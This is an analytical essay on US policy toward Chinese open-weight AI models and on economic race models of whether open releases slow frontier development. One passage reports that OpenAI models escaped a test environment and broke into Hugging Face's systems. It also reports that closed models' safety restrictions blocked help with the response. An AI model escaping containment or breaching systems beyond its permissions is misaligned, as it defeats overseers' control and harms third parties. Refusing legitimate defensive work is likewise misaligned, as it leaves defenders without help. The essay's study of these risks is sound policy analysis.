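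The government has acted more forcefully on chips. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from evading export controls by renting advanced American chips in other countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) says overseas data centers serving customers from China and several other countries must identify who is using their chips. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face new licensing requirements. A week later, the department added the Singapore computing company Megaspeed and six other businesses in Southeast Asia to the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) says the stated reason was the risk of chips reaching unauthorized users.

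These measures don't affect models that are already public, but they could make the next ones slower and more expensive to develop. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that the company usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. The new rule could delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

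### Who opposes restrictions

On July 24, while the administration was considering a ban on Chinese models, Nvidia and 24 other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. The signatories included chipmakers, server manufacturers, cloud operators, software and security companies, and venture capital funds (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). None of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google didn't sign.

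More than 200 startups and investors also formed the Little Tech Alliance, including leaders from Y Combinator, Replit and Yelp. Its first action was to send letters to the Trump administration opposing any ban. Weber and Renbarger report that AI users feared they would have to pay much more without Chinese models.

David Sacks, an investor who had been the White House's AI czar and still advised the president, called Ball's idea of using regulatory uncertainty as a weapon "completely unacceptable." After Kimi K3 came out, he also complained about "companies seeking regulatory capture," meaning those that want to shape regulation for their own benefit. Sacks was arguing against American regulation generally, including limits on new data centers and proposals for the government to approve models before release. He thought such rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones.

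Both sides stand to gain from the policies they support. Open models take revenue from OpenAI and Anthropic, but they help Nvidia sell chips, give hosting companies a product to sell and lower startups' bills. The chief executive of Rippling, who accused investors of trying "to protect their bag in Anthropic," runs a software company that is a potential customer for cheaper AI.

These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Anthropic gives up sales by refusing to serve China, and its proposal on blocking releases could have delayed its own models. Both suggest real concern about safety, although a company can also accept losses and delays if its competitors will suffer more. On the other side, a startup that wants cheap tokens can still be right that a ban wouldn't work.

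### The security case and the replies

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House China committee made the fullest official case against Chinese models in a joint report published on November 20. The committees had spent seven months examining how companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use these models. The committees worry about dependence on Chinese suppliers, hidden flaws in the models and the use of the models in cyberattacks.

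The committees compare the models to Huawei's and ZTE's network equipment. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The comparison is imperfect, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if the developer cuts off support. But models are harder to trace than equipment. Cursor, for example, built its Composer 2 coding model on a version of Kimi, and a customer might not know that.

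The House Homeland Security Committee also describes open release as a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. As evidence, its report quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding." This description is more specific than the Chinese government's general support for open source, but it comes from researchers and concerns winning customers rather than reducing American companies' profits.

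The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. In September, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete software exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that anyone can remove an open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

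In July, Semafor's columnist argued that Chinese open models weren't yet capable of doing much damage, citing Kimi K3's weak results at finding software flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro's much better results in AISI's December tests weaken that argument. The columnist's other argument, that a ban would be futile because people could still download the weights, has held up better, and it led the columnist to recommend that the government prepare for powerful models without safeguards.

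Restricting American businesses' use of Chinese models would do little to stop criminals, who can ignore a disclosure rule and run the models themselves. It could reduce dependence on those models and exposure to their hidden flaws, because fewer important systems would use them. Chip controls and defenses against distillation could reduce the danger from future attacks by delaying stronger open models. The threat from hackers is therefore a much stronger reason to limit chips than to steer Airbnb toward an American supplier.

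Open models can also help defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Safety restrictions kept closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic from helping with the response, so Hugging Face's security team used Z.ai's GLM, an open model.

The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative. In its announcement *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the House Select Committee on China questioned whether current policy leaves companies to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A strong American open model would address that concern but also reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic could charge. The White House had not made this a visible priority by August. In *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, Stan (2026) found no mention of open weights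 in the White House's new 24-page technology strategy.

### Does policy replace faster development?

Judging by their documents, the labs seem to want both restrictions on rivals and faster development. In one submission, OpenAI asked for help building data centers and suggested banning some Chinese models from them. It also sent the leaders of Congress what it called its strategic compute letter, arguing that computing power for AI is a matter of national security. Lobbying costs so little compared with training a frontier model that a company can do both. Still, these documents don't show how hard OpenAI would work if it got everything it asked for.

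The effect on development may depend on the kind of restriction. A rule that makes Chinese models more expensive to use doesn't necessarily make a better American model less valuable. In the earlier example, cutting Fable's failure rate from 10 percent to 5 percent would let Anthropic charge $10 more per job, with or without the $15 legal review. But a restriction that slows a rival's next model lets the leader's current model keep its advantage for longer, so the leader could take more time over its next one.

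If the November chip rule slows Moonshot's major releases to one a year, outsiders can see whether OpenAI and Anthropic also leave more time between their own. This would be imperfect evidence of Moonshot's influence, because the two companies also compete with each other and with Google. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that the labs were tightening their own defenses just as the government acted, so it will be hard to separate the effects of those defenses from those of the rule.

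A lab's internal plans would be better evidence. If the lab postponed a training run or cut its budget after learning that Chinese competitors would fall behind, and gave that as the reason, then policy had replaced some development. If it kept to its schedule and spent the extra revenue on more chips, the restriction had helped it go faster.

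## What a smaller prize does to the speed of a race

A leader hurries partly because being first is profitable, so an open-weight model that reduces the profit should give it less reason to hurry. But the leader also has other reasons, which the open-weight model may not affect. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these reasons in a mathematical model of a race between labs. It defines the prize as what the winner gains beyond what every participant keeps, and derives what happens when that prize shrinks.

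### How the model works

The race takes place during a future takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Several identical labs divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and capability research (making models more powerful). Safety research always gets 5 percent. Each lab chooses one share for capability research and keeps it throughout.

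A lab that does more capability research finishes sooner, but not proportionally sooner. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of that research, and every lab's total computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. A lab that uses half its computing power for research finishes in 18 months, while one that uses a quarter finishes in 22.1 months.

At any time during the takeoff, a lab can cause a catastrophe, such as losing control of its AI. Using a powerful model is dangerous, and so is training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A slower lab therefore reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to danger. In Gan's main example, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure, so delay makes everyone safer.

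Each lab tries to maximize:

chance of no catastrophe × discount for waiting × (Πp + B)

Here Π is the prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is the value of the business the lab keeps whether or not it wins. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out everyone's payoff.

A lab's chance of winning depends on who finishes first and by how much. Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by about 2.5. A lab that finishes a year before two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together. The first lab to finish can still lose, perhaps because customers can switch to a later model.

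### When a racing lab stops slowing down

Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. A total of 0.01 is about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and 1.39 is a 75 percent chance. V is how much that total would fall if all the labs took one more month, so a V of 1 percent is a drop of 0.01.

V gets smaller as the labs slow down. They keep slowing until it has fallen to a level that Gan calls the hurdle:

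V = Nr + κ(N−1)π, where π = Π/(Π+NB)

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| V | Hazard removed by one more month of delay | Depends on speed |
| N | Number of labs | 3 |
| r | Monthly discount rate (not the r of the release inequality) | 0.25% |
| κ | Contest sensitivity: each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ | 0.075 |
| Π | Prize for the winner | 3B |
| B | Value each lab keeps, win or lose | B |
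| π | Prize as a share of the labs' combined value | 0.5 |

Suppose three labs are level and one considers taking an extra month. Its delay removes only a third of V, because the other two carry on as before. Waiting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25 percent because the money arrives later. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent. With a prize of 3B, that is a loss of 0.05B out of an expected 2B, or another 2.5 percent. The lab will wait only if a third of V is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.25 percent. Gan rounds this to 8.3 percent a month.

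The hurdle for slowing down would be much lower under a common rule that set the same research share for every lab. The labs would all finish together, so none would lose its chance at the prize by waiting, and the rule would account for all the danger that a delay removes. The labs would keep slowing until V fell to r, or 0.25 percent.

| Situation | Hurdle, % a month | Share of computing power for research | Length of takeoff, months | Chance of catastrophe |
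|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Arriving first matters half as much (κ halved) | 4.5 | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
| Arriving first doesn't matter (κ = 0) | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.25 percent hurdle. It also adds to the danger, but its share depends on the order of the calculation. Ending the contest first removes 91 percent of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If each lab first has to count all the danger its own research creates, ending the contest afterward removes only 39 percent. The percentages differ because the contest and the labs' failure to count all of that danger reinforce each other, so neither figure alone measures the contest's share.

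### Making the prize smaller

An open model that leaves the winner with less profit reduces Π. The table shows the effect, calculated from Gan's formula with B starting at 1. Only the baseline is Gan's own result.

| Change | N | Π | B | π | Hurdle, % a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 8.25 |
| Prize halved | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 5.75 |
| Prize halved, fourth contender | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.27 | 7.14 |
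| Prize and B both halved | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 8.25 |
| Prize cut by a quarter, B halved | 3 | 2.25 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 9.75 |

Halving the prize lowers the hurdle by only 30 percent. The prize is just part of what a lab hopes to earn, so π drops from a half to a third, and the 0.75 points that come from impatience and from ignoring other labs' danger don't change. Open models would have to destroy about 71 percent of the prize to halve the hurdle.

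Gan's results for similar hurdles give a rough idea of the delay. A race between two labs has a hurdle of 5.0 percent and lasts 27.7 months. A race between labs that spend a quarter of their computing power on research has a hurdle of about 6.8 percent and lasts 22.1 months. Halving the prize would put the hurdle between these two, so an 18-month takeoff would stretch to between 22 and 28 months. Cutting the prize by two thirds would lower the hurdle to 4.5 percent, the same as when arriving first matters half as much, and the takeoff would last 29.4 months.

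This is the best theoretical case for calling open models decelerationist, and the modeled delay is substantial. But free weights can also bring in a new contender, because a company that downloads a strong model doesn't have to build one from scratch. With four contenders and half the prize, the hurdle is about 7.1 percent, so the new contender undoes more than half of the reduction. The takeoff would last between 18 and 22 months. If the prize fell by less than about 37 percent, adding a fourth contender would make each lab race harder than before the release.

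A fourth lab raises the hurdle partly because Gan assumes that the labs divide a fixed total danger among them, so each lab counts a smaller part of it. In another version Gan gives, every lab adds its own danger, and four labs competing for half the prize have a hurdle of about 5.4 percent, slightly lower than three do. Each lab would go a little slower, but total risk still rises with each additional lab in the cases Gan calculates.

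Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a stronger effect of the same kind. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts resources toward speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, the new lab brings its own computing power. Both models suggest that an open release does much less to slow the race if it creates another serious contender.

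### When the rest of the business shrinks too

A lab that hurries has a better chance of winning but a greater chance of losing everything in a catastrophe. If the prize and B shrink in the same proportion, the potential gain and loss from hurrying do too, so the lab's best choice stays the same. Halving both, for example, leaves the hurdle at 8.25 percent.

If B falls by a larger proportion than the prize, the labs race harder, because the prize, though smaller, makes up more of what each lab can hope to earn. In the last row of the table, the labs lose a quarter of the prize and half of their other business, and the hurdle rises to 9.75 percent.

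Open models could easily have this effect. They take over work they already do well enough, which any of the leading labs could have sold. In the routing examples from summer 2026, companies moved easy tasks to open models and kept paying for the best closed model on hard ones. That looks more like a cut in B than in the reward for being ahead.

B may fall less than sales of today's models suggest, though, because a lab that comes second in the race keeps much of the capability it can carry into later versions. Zhang and colleagues separate the value of that capability from the value of any one model version. A frontier version loses nearly all its revenue share within a year, while the carried-over capability loses only about 39 to 50 percent of its value. Nobody has measured Π and B separately for a real company, so we can't use the formula to tell whether the open releases of 2026 sped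 up the race or slowed it.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a different model in which a proportional cut in profits also has no effect. Two companies improve their technology at the same fixed pace, and each decides when to stop for good, so the model covers how far they go rather than how fast. Progress by the leading company risks a disaster that ends both companies' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning from the technology they have. A company continues as long as the percentage gain in profit from a little more progress exceeds the risk. Halving every profit leaves that percentage unchanged, so the companies don't stop any sooner. In one example, the companies compete for shares of a prize, and the prize's starting size cancels out of the calculation.

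Another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is less favorable to rent denial. Two companies sell the same product, and better technology lowers their costs. Halving the number of customers doesn't change how far the companies advance the technology. But if customers will pay less, the companies have a reason to advance it further, because the same cost saving is now a bigger percentage of a smaller profit. With their illustrative numbers, lowering the highest price any customer would pay from 5 to 4 raises the upper limit on progress from 0.59 to 0.81 on the model's scale. (They report the first figure, and the second follows from their formula.) A cheap open model lowers what customers will pay for a closed one, so it could have the same effect.

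A large fixed cost changes the result, because it doesn't shrink along with the profits. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), two players race to deploy AI that is as capable as people across the board, and the first to deploy pays a one-time cost. A player is willing to go first once the AI is worth at least:

cost of deployment / ((1 − 2 × second player's share) × chance that the AI is safe)

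Suppose deployment costs $10 billion, the AI has an even chance of being safe, and the second player gets nothing. Each player is then willing to deploy once the AI is worth $20 billion. If open models cut its value from $30 billion to $15 billion, the players wait. They also wait at $30 billion if the second player can expect a quarter of the value, because the threshold then doubles to $40 billion. An open release could therefore slow this race by lowering the total value or by letting more companies share it. The labs in Gan's model have no deployment cost, so its formula leaves out this reason to slow down.

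### If every lab published everything at once

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab immediately published all its findings about how to make models more capable. Any one lab's research would then advance all the labs equally, and they would reach the end of the takeoff together. With three labs, each would win a third of the time no matter how hard it worked.

Publication would also make each lab count the full danger of its work. When labs work separately, a lab that speeds up gets the full benefit of finishing sooner but counts only a third of the industry's danger. With a shared frontier, its research moves everyone's finishing date by a third as much and changes the total danger in the same proportion. The factor of one third cancels, so the lab keeps slowing until V = r, as under the common rule. The takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18. Ending the contest without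 sharing the frontier would lengthen it only to 55 months, because the labs would still ignore most of the danger they cause.

The result determines the total amount of research, but not how much each lab does. It assumes that contributing hurts a lab only through its effect on the shared frontier.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses similar reasoning. It suggests that the government require labs to use perhaps a quarter of their computing power for safety research and publish the results. A lab would have little reason to use this computing power to improve its models, because all its competitors would share the benefit of work that it alone had paid for.

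The open releases of 2026 are far from complete publication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models private, so they can still get ahead of one another, and κ(N−1)π stays in their hurdle. They can also study the Chinese models without sharing anything in return. Even an open-weight release usually omits the full training data, and a competitor can run a model without knowing how to train a better one.

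When labs delay publishing their findings, some of the competition returns. By Gan's formula, a two-week delay improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 3.5 percent, and a 100-day delay improves them by 28 percent. Two weeks and 100 days are roughly the usual waits for Chinese and American open weights, respectively, but these waits are counted from when a model goes on sale, so they leave out the months when only the developer knew how it worked.

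DeepSeek's December policy moves further from immediate publication by adding conditions for its most capable models. Gan also warns that published findings reach foreign rivals, an effect not included in the calculation. American labs that agreed to publish everything might slow one another down while helping Chinese labs that had not agreed to do the same.

### Limits of the numbers

Gan's assumptions of an 18-month takeoff, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe and three companies come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them only "for the sake of example." Gan also tries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, which lowers the racing hurdle to 1.7 percent. By the same formula, halving the prize lowers it only to about 1.4 percent, and then adding a fourth contender raises it to about 1.8 percent. So if AI is less dangerous than in the main example, a release that halves the prize and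 creates another contender pushes each lab to race slightly harder.

The importance of the prize is largely an assumption too. Gan chose the κ that would make labs spend half their computing power on research. Impatience and ignored danger could explain only 0.75 points of the 8.25 percent hurdle, so Gan attributed the other 7.5 points to the contest. If real labs also hurry for reasons unrelated to profit, the formula wrongly attributes the effect of those reasons to the prize and overstates what rent denial can do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes how a lab that thinks its rivals are careless may want to finish first for everyone's safety. A military or political prize would also remain if the commercial profit were gone, and Gan argues in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that a government may fear falling behind a foreign rival even if its own labs have agreed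 to slow down.

The labs in the model earn nothing from customers during the race, so the model leaves out the most direct effect of a price cut. When tokens sell for less, a lab gives up less revenue by moving chips from customers to research. That could speed up development even as the prize shrinks, provided the lab can still pay for its chips.

A smaller prize may also have no effect on labs already going as fast as they can. In Gan's model, if the takeoff would take 12 months at full speed instead of 18, labs put 95 percent of their computing power into research, the most the model allows. A modest cut in the prize might not lower that share.

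Finally, the calculations assume identical labs and apply the same loss to each. A real open release may hurt one company much more than another. Gan finds that if one of the three labs cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from a common rule. An open model that discouraged only the leader would therefore slow the race much less than the prize calculations suggest, and the leader's response could depend on how far ahead it was.

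## What a narrower lead does to the speed of a race

Developers can study an open model and build on it, so a release may shrink the leader's advantage as well as its profit. Lower profit gives the leader less reason to hurry, but a competitor close behind usually gives it more. A narrow lead can also make it easier for both sides to slow down.

### Precautions and the distance to the second team

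*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s from 0 to 1 (earlier, s stood for the share of profit). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

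A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins. At 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader's is higher than the second team's by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety below s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety, so winning would be worth slightly less than s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses the highest safety level that keeps it from trying:

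leader's safety = Δ / e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e)

The table works through two cases with an enmity of 0.8 and a leader whose capability is 1.

| | Wide lead | Narrow lead |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over the second team (Δ) | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Leader's safety | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Chance of disaster | 25% | 75% |
| Leader's score | 0.25 | 0.75 |

With the narrow lead, the leader scores higher because it drops most of its precautions. The score can't be converted into months, because the teams choose only once and the model doesn't include time. The model also includes only the speed a team gains by skipping precautions, not what it could gain by buying more chips or hiring more researchers.

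Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because a larger field is more likely to include a close rival to the leader. If each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and 0.6, the formulas give an average chance of disaster of 75 percent with two teams and 87.5 percent with five. An open release that creates new contenders could therefore make the leader less careful.

A release also lets competitors measure how good a model is. Armstrong and colleagues found the race safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster is 62.5 percent under those conditions. But AI developers can test their own models, and when each team knows only its own capability, the chance is 78 percent. It is 75 percent when both teams know both capabilities, so the information revealed by a release makes little difference to the risk in this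 example.

### Close competitors sprint and distant ones give up

Economists had already found that a clear leader can relax. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues describe two companies that need a fixed number of research steps to win a patent. In each period, a company can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It learns what its competitor did only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the one that has done more research wins, and a coin toss breaks a tie.

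A company one step behind can draw level in a single burst before the leader reacts. If it falls two steps behind, it no longer can, so it drops out and the leader continues at the cheaper pace. In an invented example, one step costs $10 million, two steps at once cost $30 million, and the leader needs only one more step to finish. The table shows how often the leader takes the expensive double step.

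| Leader's position | Patent worth $100 million | Patent worth $80 million |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its competitor | Always | Always |
| One step ahead | 40% of the time | 25% of the time |
| Two or more steps ahead | Never | Never |

When the leader is one step ahead, it has to make its pace unpredictable. If it always went slowly, its competitor would speed up to catch it. If it always went at full speed, the competitor would quit and the leader would have wasted its money.

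A smaller prize slows this leader only when it is exactly one step ahead. Suppose an open release lets a company two steps behind gain a step, and also cuts the patent's value from $100 million to $80 million. The leader used to go slowly all the time, but now sprints a quarter of the time, even though it has less to win.

*Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) reaches a similar result for races in which research may fail. The leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap closes. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) also finds that both companies work harder if the follower catches up. By contrast, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) finds that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no competitor. Escape-competition theory makes the related prediction that companies at similar levels innovate more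 to get ahead.

Trailing AI developers have less reason to quit than the loser of a patent race, because they can still sell a cheaper model. A leader in AI may therefore never be able to slow down as much as patent-race models predict.

Laboratory experiments give the theory mixed support. *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* tested Harris and Vickers' 1987 model and found that leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and that the race did not come to resemble a monopoly as the gap widened. In a more recent experiment, Kassab and Xie (2025) found that tied players put in the most effort and followers the least, with leaders in between. Their experiment also included rounds with spillovers, in which one player's research benefits the other. Spillovers are the closest thing in these experiments to an open release, and players invested more after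 a round that had them.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 people play an AI race in pairs. Each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or unsafely and advance one and a half. Unsafe choices paid more right away but increased the risk of a setback for a player who went on to win or tie.

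Players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and those who were ahead less often. If AI developers behave the same way, a release that closes the gap could make the leader less careful and the follower more careful. However, the experiment's planned hypotheses failed, and this result came from a later exploratory analysis. The effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis. The opponent's previous choice was a more reliable predictor.

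### How fast a leader must move to stay ahead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan gives an equation for how a lead changes when a competitor both does its own research and learns from the leader:

monthly change in the lead = ν − a − δG

Here ν is the leader's speed, a is the progress the competitor makes through its own research, and G is the size of the lead. The diffusion rate, δ, is the share of the lead that the competitor closes each month by picking up what the leader has discovered. The lead holds steady when ν equals a + δG.

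For example, if a is 1 and the lead is 6, the leader has to move at 1.6 to keep its lead when the diffusion rate is 0.1. If the rate doubles to 0.2, it has to move at 2.2, which is 38 percent faster. If it stays at 1.6, its lead shrinks and levels off near 3, because the competitor has less left to copy as it gets closer.

A release could also improve competitors' own research. If a rises from 1 to 1.6 while diffusion stays at 0.1, the leader again needs a speed of 2.2. But this is a more serious threat to a leader that doesn't speed up, because competitors' own research, unlike diffusion, doesn't slow down as the gap closes.

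| Change | Speed needed to keep a lead of 6 | Lead after a year at speed 1.6 | Where the lead is heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 6 | 6 |
| Diffusion rate doubles | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3 |
| Competitor's own research rises to 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 0 |

The equation gives the speed a leader needs, but the leader may not be willing to pay for it. A company that can't afford a speed of 2.2 may accept a smaller lead.

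In Gan's main scenario, one country is six months behind another and would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped completely. To match those assumptions, the follower must close about 10.6 percent of the gap each month through diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader, which supplies 81 percent of its progress at the start. These rates are fitted to the scenario's assumptions. They cover diffusion in general, so they don't measure the effect of open weights.

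### Do weights transfer enough know-how?

In Gan's equation, knowledge flows from the leader to the follower, but most strong open models come from developers that are behind the leader. Publishing such a model can't immediately bring anyone closer to the leader than its developer already is. For example, Kimi K3's release helped developers that trailed Moonshot, but it did not by itself reduce Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, because OpenAI's best model was already stronger than K3.

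The gap at the frontier narrows only if someone builds a model better than K3. Moonshot might improve faster with help from outsiders, or another company might start from K3 and overtake Moonshot. A company with the weights can train the model further, examine its design and use its answers to train other models. But to train a stronger model from scratch, it still needs chips, experienced staff and usually its own data and code. Cursor built a coding model on Kimi but still used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for part of a large job.

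The record of open releases also suggests that weights alone don't close the gap. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag behind the leaders at release was only a week shorter than Llama 3.1's, after more than two years of strong open releases. If published weights carried most of the know-how needed at the frontier, the lag should have shrunk more. The evidence is weak, though, because the leaders were also speeding up, and open developers might have fallen much further behind without one another's models.

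Open weights probably do more to bring weaker developers up to the level of the best open model than to help anyone catch the leader. That could change as models get better at AI research. A company with enough chips could then run an open model as a team of researchers, without knowing how its developer trained it. In the equation, *a* would rise for everyone who downloads the weights. Gan assumes that as models improve over the takeoff period, research with the same computing power becomes ten times as fast, so access to a strong open model could matter a great deal by then.

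### When a narrow lead makes slowing easier

Close competitors don't have to race. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can each change speed at any time, from 0 (a full stop) to 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed below 1. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

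In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half the maximum speed. The leader has gone exactly as far as is safe, and its competitor is 0.1 behind, a gap it could cover in 0.1 units of time at full speed. The table gives the value of each of the leader's options relative to its initial profit. The last figure follows from the paper's formulas.

| Leader's choice | Value |
|---|---|
| Keep racing | 0.345 |
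| Slow down until the competitor catches up, then race again | 0.340 |
| Slow down, then continue together at the safe speed | 0.370 |

The leader slows down if it expects the competitor to do the same after catching up, but keeps racing if it expects the competitor to race regardless. Both outcomes are stable, so neither company can reach the better one by slowing down on its own.

The size of the lead matters because the leader gives up profit while it waits. By the same formulas, slowing down immediately is better than racing forever only if the lead is less than about 0.29. A leader that is 0.4 ahead would not slow down at once, but it might if an open release cut its lead to 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues get the opposite result, in which a smaller lead always means fewer precautions unless the lead is large enough for complete safety.

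The difference arises because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, whereas these companies can watch each other and respond. But both companies prefer the slower pace only if the risk of disaster is high enough, and there are only two of them. An open release that created several more contenders would probably make an understanding to go slower harder to reach.

An agreement to slow down is also harder to sustain if companies can hide their progress. In an extension of the model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new capability becomes public only after a fixed lag. A company that secretly returns to full speed then gains a lead equal to the lag multiplied by the difference between full speed and the agreed speed. If the companies had agreed on half speed and the lag were six months, the cheater would gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress before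 its competitor could respond.

How much the lag matters depends on the risk. When the risk is low, the companies race however short the lag is, and when it is high enough, they can keep to the slower pace even with a long lag. In between, the agreement holds only if the lag is below a certain length. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find a related problem. If companies take long enough to notice that a competitor has stopped, both may keep going until disaster strikes, because stopping first wouldn't persuade the other to stop in time.

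Publishing weights does little to shorten this lag, because it happens only after the developer has had the model to itself. Open competition could even lengthen the lag, since a leader that fears distillation may keep its best model private longer. That gives competitors less to learn from, but it also makes it harder for them to trust an agreement to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies commit to revealing internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as METR.

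### Combining the prize and the lead

A release shrinks the leader's prize if customers can use the model instead of the leader's, and it narrows the lead if other developers learn from it how to build something better.

| What a developer publishes | Effect on the leader's prize | Effect on the leader's lead |
|---|---|---|
| A strong model that any host can sell, with little about its training | Large | Small |
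| A strong model for research only, such as Mistral Large 2 under its free license | Small | Small to moderate |
| Training methods, data and code, without a strong model | Small at first | Potentially large |
| A strong model together with all of these | Large | Potentially large |
| A small model for laptops | Small | Small |

Most of the releases that worried investors in 2026 were closest to the first row, so they should have reduced the prize more than the lead.

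If a release affects both the leader's lead (Δ) and enmity (e), Armstrong and colleagues' formula offers one way to compare the two effects. The leader's safety is Δ/e, so the leader becomes more careful if enmity falls by a larger percentage than the lead. In business terms, enmity is one minus the ratio of the loser's payoff to the winner's. If the winner gets $10 billion and the other companies keep $2 billion each, enmity is 0.8, and a leader with a lead of 0.4 has a safety of 0.5.

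If an open model cuts the winner's payoff from $10 billion to $4 billion and leaves the others' at $2 billion, enmity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. With the lead still at 0.4, the leader raises its safety from 0.5 to 0.8. If the release also cuts the lead to 0.25, safety stays at 0.5, and a lead below 0.25 makes the race more dangerous than it was before the release. But if the others' payoffs fall in the same proportion as the winner's, to $0.8 billion, enmity stays at 0.8 and safety changes only if the lead does.

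Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, apply the same logic to another way of shrinking the prize, an agreement that the winner will donate part of any enormous profit to good causes. If companies pledge half of that profit to causes they value as highly as their own profit, the effective enmity halves and safety doubles for the same lead, up to the maximum of 1. Unlike an open release, such an agreement doesn't help competitors catch up.

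The contest between labs in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a different answer, because the first lab to finish doesn't always win. If p is the leader's chance of winning, its gain from finishing a month sooner, as a share of what it expects to earn, is:

κp(1 − p)Π / (Πp + B)

The table applies this to a leader with two equal competitors. The prize, Π, starts at three times B, the business each lab keeps in any case, and is then halved. The figures leave out the danger of going faster.

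| Leader's head start | Gain with the full prize | Gain with half the prize |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 6 months | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| 12 months | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| 24 months | 1.3% | 1.0% |

A release that halves the prize and eliminates a 12-month head start lowers the leader's gain from 2.1 to 1.7 percent, so the leader has less reason to hurry. If the head start had been 24 months, the same release would raise the gain from 1.3 to 1.7 percent, giving the leader more reason to hurry. With a head start of six months or less, losing it makes almost no difference, and the smaller prize matters much more.

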